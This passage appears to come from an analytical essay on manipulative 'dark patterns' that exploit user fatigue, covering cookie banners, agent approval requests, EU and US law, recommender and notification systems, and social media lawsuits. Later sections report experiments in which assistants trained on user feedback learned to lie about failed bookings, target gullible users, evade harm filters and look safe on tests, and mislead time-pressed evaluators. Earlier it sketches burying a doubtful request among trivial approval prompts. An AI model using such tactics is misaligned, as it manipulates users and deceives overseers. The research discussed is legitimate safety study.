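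Repetition can raise sales even if nobody gets tired. Suppose Dana has a 12% chance of agreeing to renew each time the assistant asks, regardless of her earlier answers. After five requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 47%. The true figure would be lower, because someone who has refused four times probably means it. To show that nagging works through fatigue, a researcher would have to find that the chance of acceptance rises from one request to the next.

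Cookie banners are the most familiar example of repeated requests. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner contained no dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while changes to the banner's appearance had smaller effects. This is consistent with Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that effort deters people from declining. However, people might accept cookies because they are tired of banners, don't mind sharing the data, or have always done so, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

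Bogliacino and colleagues provide better evidence of how carefully people check what they approve. They showed some participants a prompt summarising their choice and asked them to confirm or change it. Among people who had seen a dark pattern and had been made to wait before choosing, 47% chose inconsistently, the same as without the prompt. Among hurried people, the prompt reduced the figure by a couple of percentage points at most, which could be chance. The participants had money at stake and the summary in front of them, so an "Are you sure?" screen seems to give little protection against an earlier bad decision.

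AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often ask for permission before they act. Suppose an agent handles Dana's household paperwork and asks for her approval 40 times a day, and she wants 39 of the things it asks about. She will approve 97.5% of the requests if she reads them all carefully and 100% if she approves them without reading, so a high approval rate is very weak evidence that she is paying attention. To measure her attention, a tester could occasionally include a harmless request that she has good reason to refuse, and count how often she notices.

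She may also have a good reason not to read. In the earlier example with β = 1, a rested Dana acted once she was about 88% sure. If 97.5% of the agent's requests are fine, she is already surer than that before she looks at the next one, so she would approve it unread even when rested, unhurried and calm. This is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but she can't tell whether a request could do serious harm until she reads it.

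An assistant that wanted Dana to approve one doubtful request could therefore surround it with dozens of trivial ones, and this could work even if they didn't tire her. A developer could cause the same problem accidentally by making the assistant ask permission for everything, for safety. Asking only about consequential actions would give Dana more reason to read each request, because a larger share would deserve a refusal.

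### What a conversation adds to a fixed interface

A chatbot can use all the designs described so far. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) mainly examined which dark patterns from earlier research could apply to chatbots. Their study, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, lists 37. Some still depend on buttons. In certain long conversations, for example, ChatGPT displayed a message suggesting a break, with a prominent black button for continuing to chat and a much fainter option that read "This was helpful". Most of the list describes how a pattern could appear in a chatbot, with a few examples, so it doesn't show how common each pattern is.

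A chatbot has further opportunities to steer users because it writes a new message after each reply. Joshi and colleagues note that it could adapt its appeals to one person's personality and reuse those that had worked on that person before. It could also respond to how the person has just said they feel, which a shopping site would have to infer. Targeting users when they are vulnerable is one of the 37 patterns Joshi and colleagues list, but they say they have no evidence of companies doing it.

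A request can also blend into the help around it. In an interview for 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria compares the offers that chatbots make after each answer to infinite scroll, the social media design in which a page never ends. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, found the same pattern in chat logs from ChatGPT and Claude, where the chatbots praised the question, answered it, and then suggested something else to do. One such offer may be useful, but a long series could keep someone talking until late at night.

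Hiniker and colleagues also give an example that closely resembles state shaping. People in romantic relationships with chatbots said they had been accused of not really loving the chatbot, or of being secretly interested in someone else. One user said arguments quickly used up the free message limit, "and then you have to pay". A person who reaches a paywall in the middle of a quarrel is upset and wants to resolve it, which makes it a good moment to sell a subscription. The user's account doesn't show that the company planned this, or that the chatbot had learned from sales to start quarrels. The chatbot may instead have been imitating quarrels in fiction. The researchers relied partly on excerpts that users had chosen to share, so they can't say how often this happens.

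Dark patterns that come from a model's behaviour are also harder to find than those a designer built into a page. Mathur and colleagues could search thousands of sites because a shop shows much the same text to all its visitors. If an assistant pressures only users who mention being tired, and words the pressure differently for each one, an inspector who signs in with a new account may see nothing unusual. The operator's own records would be the best place to look.

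### What someone would have to prove in Europe

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the rule that comes closest to banning state shaping. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

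To apply this rule to Dana, a regulator would have to show that the countdown impaired her ability to decide and that she would otherwise have let the plan lapse. Her own testimony would be weak evidence of either. A comparison of similar users who did and didn't see the countdown would be much better evidence, and the operator may already have one in its A/B tests. Significant harm would be the hardest part to prove, because paying 120 dollars for unwanted storage probably doesn't meet that threshold for one person. The article also mentions harm to groups, which may help the regulator when an assistant does the same to a million people.

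Under the Act's preamble, the provider doesn't need to have intended the harm, which matters when an assistant learned its tactics in training. A company could still argue that a countdown its assistant discovered by trial and error was not a "purposefully" manipulative technique. But the words "objective, or the effect" suggest that courts should consider a technique's effects as well as its purpose. This seems the better reading, because the rule would otherwise miss many of the tactics that reinforcement learning can produce.

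Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt, but loneliness is excluded because anyone can experience it. By the same reasoning, ordinary tiredness would not count. A regulator could use Article 5(1)(a) against an assistant that waits until midnight, but would have to treat the hidden timing as a manipulative technique.

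The Act also does little to stop an assistant from detecting fatigue. It requires operators to inform people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data such as their face or voice, and it bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. But under the preamble, emotions don't include physical states such as pain and fatigue. These rules also wouldn't cover an assistant that inferred Dana's mood from her typed words, because the text of a message is not biometric data.

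Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't limit the causes of the impairment or require proof of significant harm. It names two designs related to fatigue on which the Commission may issue guidance: asking again after a user has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Anyone alleging a breach would still have to show that the interface impaired users' decisions, but might not have to show that any particular user was tired.

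The article applies only to online platforms, which share users' content with the public, so it may not reach a private conversation with an assistant. It also leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Many cases about sales therefore fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005. Bogliacino and colleagues explain that a practice is unfair under the directive if it is deceptive, coercive or below professional standards, and is likely to cause an average consumer to make a decision they would not have made otherwise.

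The law assumes that this average consumer is reasonably attentive, which Dana is unlikely to be after two hours of tax forms. Bogliacino and colleagues treat people who had time to wait as average consumers and people in a hurry as vulnerable ones, because the law gives extra protection to some people in vulnerable situations. They propose their experiment as a way to produce evidence for such cases. A regulator could use it to show that a design makes people contradict their own preferences, not just that it raises sales. The emotional design that promoted the better package would have passed this test, although a ban on effective pressure would have prohibited it.

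The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to close some of the gaps. Its public consultation in 2025 covered dark patterns, addictive design, personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities, and problems with subscriptions. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. Until they do, it is uncertain what a regulator would have to prove under the Act.

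### American law and the Amazon Prime case

The largest American case about these designs did not require proof of anyone's state of mind. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling needlessly complicated. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds.

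The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires subscription sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can show that cancellation isn't simple by counting the steps, without proving that they tired anyone out. This makes the law easy to apply to long procedures, but it offers little help against an assistant that signs a user up by asking one clear question when they are least likely to think it over.

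The FTC also has a broader power to act against unfair practices. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A person's state of mind could affect whether the injury was reasonably avoidable. If an assistant had frightened Dana and, within the same minute, asked her to pay, a lawyer could argue that she had no fair chance to avoid the mistake. The operator would reply that she could have closed the window.

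State legislatures have recently begun to regulate chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for lawmakers by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most of the new laws aim to prevent self-harm, emotional dependence and delusional thinking, and ten contain provisions for minors. Under laws passed in 2025, companion chatbots in New York must already remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and those in California must remind users known to be minors just as often to take a break.

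A prosecutor enforcing one of these reminder rules only has to show that the reminder was missing, which is much simpler than proving that a long conversation left someone less deliberate. But three hours is a long time between reminders when an alarming message can take effect in seconds. JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead of content, and lists efforts to prolong conversations among the features of concern. It also says there is little evidence so far that such features cause emotional harm across the population, which would make a law requiring proof of causation difficult to use.

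### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period avoids the question of proof. People in the EU who buy something online usually have 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to let them do this on the website or app itself. A US federal rule gives buyers three business days, but it covers sales in places such as the buyer's home and excludes purchases made entirely online, so it would not protect Dana.

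A right to withdraw suits states that pass within days, but it helps only people who think about the purchase again. Suppose Dana has a 57% chance of renewing her plan at midnight, as in the earlier example with a push, and would let it lapse 88% of the time if she reconsidered while rested. If one in ten customers like her reconsiders, the share who end up with the plan falls only from 57% to 52%. About two thirds would have to reconsider to bring that share down to 23%, the share who would have renewed if the assistant had asked them while they were rested.

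Experiments on shorter interventions have had mixed results. Bogliacino and colleagues tested a confirmation prompt they called a "cool down", which gave people a second look but no time to recover, and found no clear effect. Sin and colleagues found that several ways of countering dark patterns reduced impulse buying to varying degrees. Neither result shows how many people would use a right that lasts for two weeks.

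A stricter rule could require customers to confirm a purchase the next day before it takes effect, so that doing nothing would cancel the sale. If Dana and others like her all reconsidered while rested, only about 7% would both accept at midnight and confirm in the morning. But the rule would also stop some people who want the plan from getting it. Under the same assumptions, someone who prefers renewing by 2 units would complete both steps only 70% of the time, and a customer who meant to confirm but forgot could lose her photos.

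## What recommender and notification systems show

People designed most of the interfaces described so far, such as the countdowns and the long cancellation pages. A recommender system instead learns from users' behaviour which posts or videos to show them, and a notification system can learn when to interrupt them. Either could discover ways of influencing people that nobody designed. The evidence about such systems can support three claims, of increasing strength:

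- *Profit*: the operator gains when people use the system less deliberately.
- *Timing*: the system chooses when to act according to the user's current state. This is state exploitation if it picks out moments when the user is less deliberate.
- *Learned production*: training has taught the system to make users less deliberate, because doing so raised its reward.

There is good evidence that recommender and notification systems benefit when users are less deliberate, and some evidence that they time what they send for those moments. None of the studies and court cases below establishes that a deployed system has learned to make its users less deliberate. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that learned to change its users, but those users were simulated.

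To establish learned production, a researcher would have to show that a system's actions make people less deliberate, that this raises the system's reward, and that the system would act differently if it didn't. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a feed affects people. Testing the rest usually requires the operator's data and control over the system's training.

### How engagement can rise while users do worse

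Dana opens a video app to watch a few clips and is still watching an hour later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of sessions like this one, in which the user has two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. If a clip appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop; otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue.

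Suppose that each clip is worth v to Dana while she still wants to watch, and nothing after that. Following each clip, she still wants more with probability q. A clip appeals to System 1 with probability p, and the time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. In the basic version of the model, we then get

expected clips = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p).

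On each line, the first term covers the clips Dana wanted to watch, and the second covers those she watched after she'd had enough. The table uses invented values of v = 1.4, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that a clip appeals to System 1 (p) | Clips per session | Dana's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | −1 |

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so in the last row Dana would stop using it. If an operator made its clips steadily more compulsive, her sessions would get longer until p passed two thirds, when she would suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users quit "cold turkey".

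The operator could also lengthen sessions by offering better clips. If Dana wanted to watch six on average instead of five, and none appealed to System 1, her welfare would be 2.4. In the second row of the table, she also watches six clips, but her welfare is only 1. The operator can't distinguish these cases by session length alone. The operator in the model goes wrong even though it is trying to please its users, because it assumes that whatever they do is what they want.

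The model doesn't show how common such sessions are. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some of them received a tool for limiting their future screen time, and they cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. People who already used their phones as much as they planned to would have had little reason to cut back. Others were paid to use the apps less for a few weeks, and they continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

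This is strong evidence that companies profit from unplanned use, since those that sell advertising earn money from it as well as from planned use. The 31% figure depends on the economic model, unlike the 16% reduction. We can't tell from either figure whether the apps weakened people's self-control or benefited from its existing limits.

### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

A recommender trained on hurried behaviour may also learn tendencies that its users would reject on reflection. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. They told one group that it had only five minutes and showed it a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other group had 15 minutes and a much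 slower clock, and was told that this was plenty of time.

In an experiment by Agan and colleagues, people were more likely to choose a film if the name of the person recommending it suggested someone from their own group. The difference was 1.4 percentage points among unhurried people and 3.1 points among hurried people. The researchers then trained one simple recommender system on the unhurried people's choices and another on the hurried people's. The first ranked own-group recommendations about one place above the others, and the second ranked them about 2.7 places above.

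The names work much like a push, so if hurry makes people easier to steer, the names should affect hurried people more, as they did here. But a rough calculation from the reported uncertainties suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 3.1 points could be chance. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the names had an effect of 0.8 points without hurry and 0.5 points with it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The recommender trained on hurried choices again showed the larger bias, but a ranking can amplify a chance pattern in its training data as easily as a real one.

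Agan and colleagues looked for the same problem on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens and say how much they wanted to see the posts in their News Feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by other friends. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about interacting with posts, which would explain the difference. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar bias of 1.11 places in the News Feed and no clear bias in friend suggestions.

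The two features differ in many other ways, and the researchers couldn't inspect either algorithm. The comparisons also control for slightly different things, because users were asked how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The audits suggest that Facebook's ranking learned from behaviour that users hadn't thought much about, much as an assistant might mistake Dana's midnight renewals for her preferences. The audits don't show that Facebook gained from the bias, or that its feed made anyone scroll more automatically.

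### Ranking and emotion

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

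This is the closest evidence from feeds to learned production, because ranking for engagement led the system to show posts that upset people. But Milli and colleagues didn't test whether upset users decided less carefully, or whether being upset made them engage. People may reply to a hostile post because they think the subject is important. If anger explains the replies, the algorithm could increase engagement by provoking it without planning ahead, as with the single message that both alarms Dana and asks her to renew.

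Researchers can directly test how ranking affects emotion by changing people's feeds. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of their friends' negative posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). Among 689,003 users, those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, with *d* no higher than 0.02. In the group that saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by about one in every thousand words written. The words people post are also an imperfect measure of how they feel.

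The experiment became notorious because Facebook hadn't told users they were taking part. Kramer and colleagues argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published a statement of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rules that bind university researchers. Companies run A/B tests without specific consent all the time, but critics objected to this one because it set out to change people's moods.

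Piccardi and colleagues found a way to run such experiments with volunteers and without the platform's help. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025) describes software that reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and the software showed people more or fewer of them. This shifted people's feelings about the opposing party by more than two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder straight away.

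Ranking can therefore change people's emotions, at least a little. But the experimenters chose which posts to move, so their results don't show what X's or Facebook's own algorithms had learned to do. Neither experiment measured decision quality. The evidence that strong emotion makes people easier to steer is also very weak, so a feed that reliably made Dana angry might not make her any more likely to buy something.

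### Notifications and long horizons

People who receive too many notifications may turn them off, so designers have a reason to build notification systems that plan ahead. *Should I Send This Notification?* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) describes a reinforcement learning system that predicts how each notification will affect a user's behaviour over several days. In an A/B test on a major social network, it sent fewer notifications than the existing system, people opened a larger share of them, and overall engagement stayed the same. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that LinkedIn has also deployed a notification policy trained with deep Q-learning.

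Recommender and notification systems can learn to time their actions to a user's state, though neither paper describes one that looks for fatigue or low mood. An operator could test whether a system was exploiting less deliberate states by checking whether people who respond at the times it most often selects are more likely to regret responding, or to contradict choices they made when rested.

O'Brien and colleagues' result is also evidence that longer horizons don't necessarily make a system more manipulative. It fits the earlier example, in which Dana might mute her assistant for good, so restraint was worthwhile only over a long horizon.

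Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) that people who had seen poor advertisements in Google's search results became less likely to click on later ones. Google took this into account and halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. Keeping them would have looked better in an experiment that measured only immediate revenue.

Clickbait can also become less profitable over a longer horizon. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos that merely attracted clicks, which made misleading titles less rewarding. But people can watch more and be worse off. In the table above, Dana watches 30% more clips when p rises from 0 to 0.6, while her welfare falls by three quarters. A longer horizon protects her from practices that eventually drive her away, but does much less to prevent compulsive use that she regrets and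 keeps returning to.

### Games and health apps

Some games set their difficulty by calculating what will keep a person playing. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) describes a system that Electronic Arts used in several of its games. It represents a player's progress as a network of states, such as being on the third attempt at level 12. From each state, the player can win and advance, lose and try again, or quit. The system estimates the probability of each outcome and sets the difficulty to maximise the expected amount of play over the whole game.

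Suppose Dana quits after 30% of losses and 5% of wins, and would otherwise play another 20 rounds. On average, she then plays 19 more rounds after a win and 14 after a loss, so the system should make the level easier. Near the end of the game, the system can gain by making her lose. If a win would leave two rounds to play and a loss would leave six, she would play an average of 1.9 more rounds after a win and 4.2 after a loss.

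Xue and colleagues reported that the method increased engagement by up to 9%, with no overall effect on revenue. It is an example of a deployed system that changes a person's situation so that they use it more later. However, the states in the model are positions in a game, and the researchers didn't measure how carefully players decided to continue. A player who keeps going because the game is no longer frustrating may be choosing well. Showing learned production would require evidence that the adjustments made players continue when, on reflection, they would rather have stopped.

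Health apps use similar methods to choose a good moment for advice. Researchers call a person *receptive* when they are able and willing to take in a message and act on it. In *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, Mishra and colleagues (2021) tested whether better timing improves receptivity, using Ally, a chatbot that encourages people to walk more. The app randomly assigned each message to be sent either at a random time or at a time a machine-learning model picked based on the person's context. The models improved receptivity by up to 40% compared with random timing. One model kept learning about each person, and people responded better to its messages as the study went on.

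This is clear evidence that a system can time its messages, but this one looked for moments when people could pay attention, and its users had chosen an app meant to get them walking. If the same software were rewarded for purchases, and people bought more when distracted, it could select for distracted moments instead. An auditor who learned only that an assistant predicts "receptivity" would therefore need to ask what counts as a response, because the model could be predicting when Dana will read a renewal notice carefully or just when she will press Renew.

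### What lawsuits over compulsive use have established

The companies' own documents are further evidence of profit. Since 2025, lawyers suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over harm to young people have made some of them public. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes several that lawyers presented in a Los Angeles court. According to TikTok's documents, its design reduces users' agency and produces a "slot machine effect". Snap's link compulsive use to "streaks", which count the days on which users exchange messages. According to YouTube's, people who watch videos for a quick mood boost can become addicted.

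School districts made more detailed allegations in a federal case. According to *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* (Duffy, 2025), their brief quoted an internal TikTok document's statement that minors lack the "executive mental function" to control their screen time. The districts also alleged that TikTok executives rejected a time limit that would have shut users out, because less scrolling would mean fewer advertisements. TikTok's actual limit lets users enter a passcode and continue. According to *We're basically pushers* (The Markup, 2026), the districts claimed that Meta's researchers had found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%.

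Meta and TikTok called the brief misleading, and Meta accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. Duffy notes that CNN could not verify the documents. In a Meta pilot study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta dropped the research because of these results. Meta said it stopped because the study couldn't separate the effects of quitting from what participants expected quitting to do. These are hard to separate because participants know whether they have quit.

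The brief also criticised late-night notifications. These would be state exploitation if a company chose the hour because tired teenagers were more likely to respond. The hour alone doesn't establish this, since a phone may buzz at midnight because a friend has just sent a message. A comparison of responses to the same notifications at different hours would be better evidence, particularly if the company had used the results to set its schedule.

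In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). The damages totaled $6 million, of which Meta would pay $4.2 million (Schulze and Leib, 2026, *Jury finds Meta, YouTube negligent in social media addiction trial*). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). By July, both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA, 2026, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

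The verdict provides little evidence about whether a system can learn to make its users less deliberate. The jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos the woman had seen, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They were judging features that people had designed, and could not consider whether an algorithm had learned to show her material that kept her scrolling. Before the trial, Meta's lawyer argued that although Facebook also has notifications and endless scroll, the woman wasn't addicted to it because she wasn't addicted to its content. If content does make the difference, the ranking algorithm's choices, which the jury had to ignore, matter more.

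Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) disputes the science behind the case, arguing that experts reject the claim that social media is addictive. But a company can profit from less deliberate use whether or not heavy users are clinically addicted. The argument from Allcott and colleagues' evidence depends only on people using their phones more than they would choose to in advance.

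Other cases have ended without findings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a federal trial about a week after it began, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify about how the company designs its products. According to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, introduce pauses and stop sending children push notifications during weekday school hours. In November, Snap settled the second Los Angeles case soon after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the other three companies had already settled.

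## How training on user feedback can teach an assistant to manipulate

Chat assistants are easier for outside researchers to study than a social network's ranking algorithm, which they can't retrain. Researchers can download a language model, train it on users' ratings and compare its replies before and after. Some companies have also published results from optimising chatbots for signals from real customers. In these experiments, assistants learned tactics that nobody had asked for and, in one case, used them only on the users most likely to reward them. None of the experiments shows an assistant learning to make its users less deliberate.

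### How a tactic spreads through training

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Dana's assistant writes to thousands of customers like her, and one reply in a thousand warns the customer that their photos are at risk and starts a countdown. By the earlier figures, 57% of the customers who get this reply renew, compared with 23% of those who get a plain reply with the same large Renew button.

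In the simplest kind of training, the model imitates the conversations that ended in a renewal. Alarming replies are more common in those conversations than in the rest, so the retrained model sends more of them. The process then repeats with new customers. Each round multiplies the ratio of alarming to plain replies by 0.57 / 0.23, or about 2.5. Alarming replies grow from 0.1% of the total to 9% after five rounds, 59% after eight and 90% after ten.

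Commercial training is usually gentler, since developers limit how far the model can drift from its starting point and reward other qualities too. But a model can still learn to manipulate as long as its replies vary somewhat and the training signal rises when customers are flustered. This kind of training can't reinforce a tactic the model never tries, so it favours short tactics that resemble what the model already writes.

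### An assistant trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a loop like this one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In three of their four settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini did this. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

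| Setting | Simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as gambling or violence, and wants approval | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To lie that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that the user tries it |
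| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the assistant behaved well almost all the time, apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she has thought of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant calls her plan clever and suggests how to avoid getting caught. Training had similar effects on three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google.

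The researchers had designed these users to reward bad replies, so the high ratings for those replies aren't surprising. The more informative findings are that the original safety training stopped working so quickly, and that the assistant learned the behaviour even when very few users rewarded it.

In a second version of the therapy setting, as few as 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest preferred sound advice. The assistant received background on each user that hinted at who was gullible or depended on it too much. It learned to encourage the gameable users' bad habits while still advising everyone else properly.

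The assistant could also learn which users to target from hints unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their backgrounds differed only in favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded encouragement, and users who liked blue didn't. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original hints. In another follow-up, the backgrounds were identical, so the assistant could tell users apart only by what they said in conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

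Gullibility is a lasting trait, so exploiting it isn't quite state exploitation. But if training can teach an assistant to use a favourite colour, it can presumably teach it to use "I'm exhausted" too, if exhausted users give better ratings. The experiment provides much less evidence about state shaping. The researchers decided in advance which users were gameable, and in the main therapy experiment the assistant sent only one reply per conversation, so it had no chance to make a sensible user vulnerable first.

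### Why the obvious fixes failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting this helped little, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the assistant looked safer than it was. These tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since scores often barely changed after harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the researchers found no difference from the original model's scores.

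They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

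A filter like this removes only the tactics that the judge recognises, so training still rewards the others. State shaping could easily get past it, because a judge might not flag forty polite questions about Dana's settings.

The assistant's reasoning did not reliably reveal the manipulation either. When the researchers let the trained assistant write private notes before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. This resembles the caring assistant described earlier, which thinks it knows better than Dana. But the researchers had not used such notes in training, so this assistant learned the tactic before it wrote the caring justification.

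Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had good experiences after making harmful choices. No real people took part, because repeatedly training a model on them would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would give this kind of feedback, which seems likely. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which cites their experiment, is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

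### Evaluators with little time

The experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) involved real people. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from a model of human judgement. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked little more than that. New evaluators then judged work from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

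People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after training, although hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The models had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the kinds of tests people usually run.

Writing an unreadable program is one way to lower someone's decision quality. Evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31% to 46%. If we treat these errors as random, the Boltzmann rule implies that β fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. But a lower β can't fully explain the results in the same version of the passage task, where the error rate rose from 43% to 59%, because people guessing at random would have been wrong only half the time. The trained model's arguments must also have led people towards wrong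 answers.

Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limits before and after the models' training, so their results don't show whether time pressure made the arguments more effective. The models also did nothing to create that pressure. But a developer who collects ratings from people in a hurry will reward answers whose flaws those people fail to notice.

### Programs that learned to influence players

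Two other experiments tested learned policies on people over many turns, using games instead of conversation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary program against this simulated person, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

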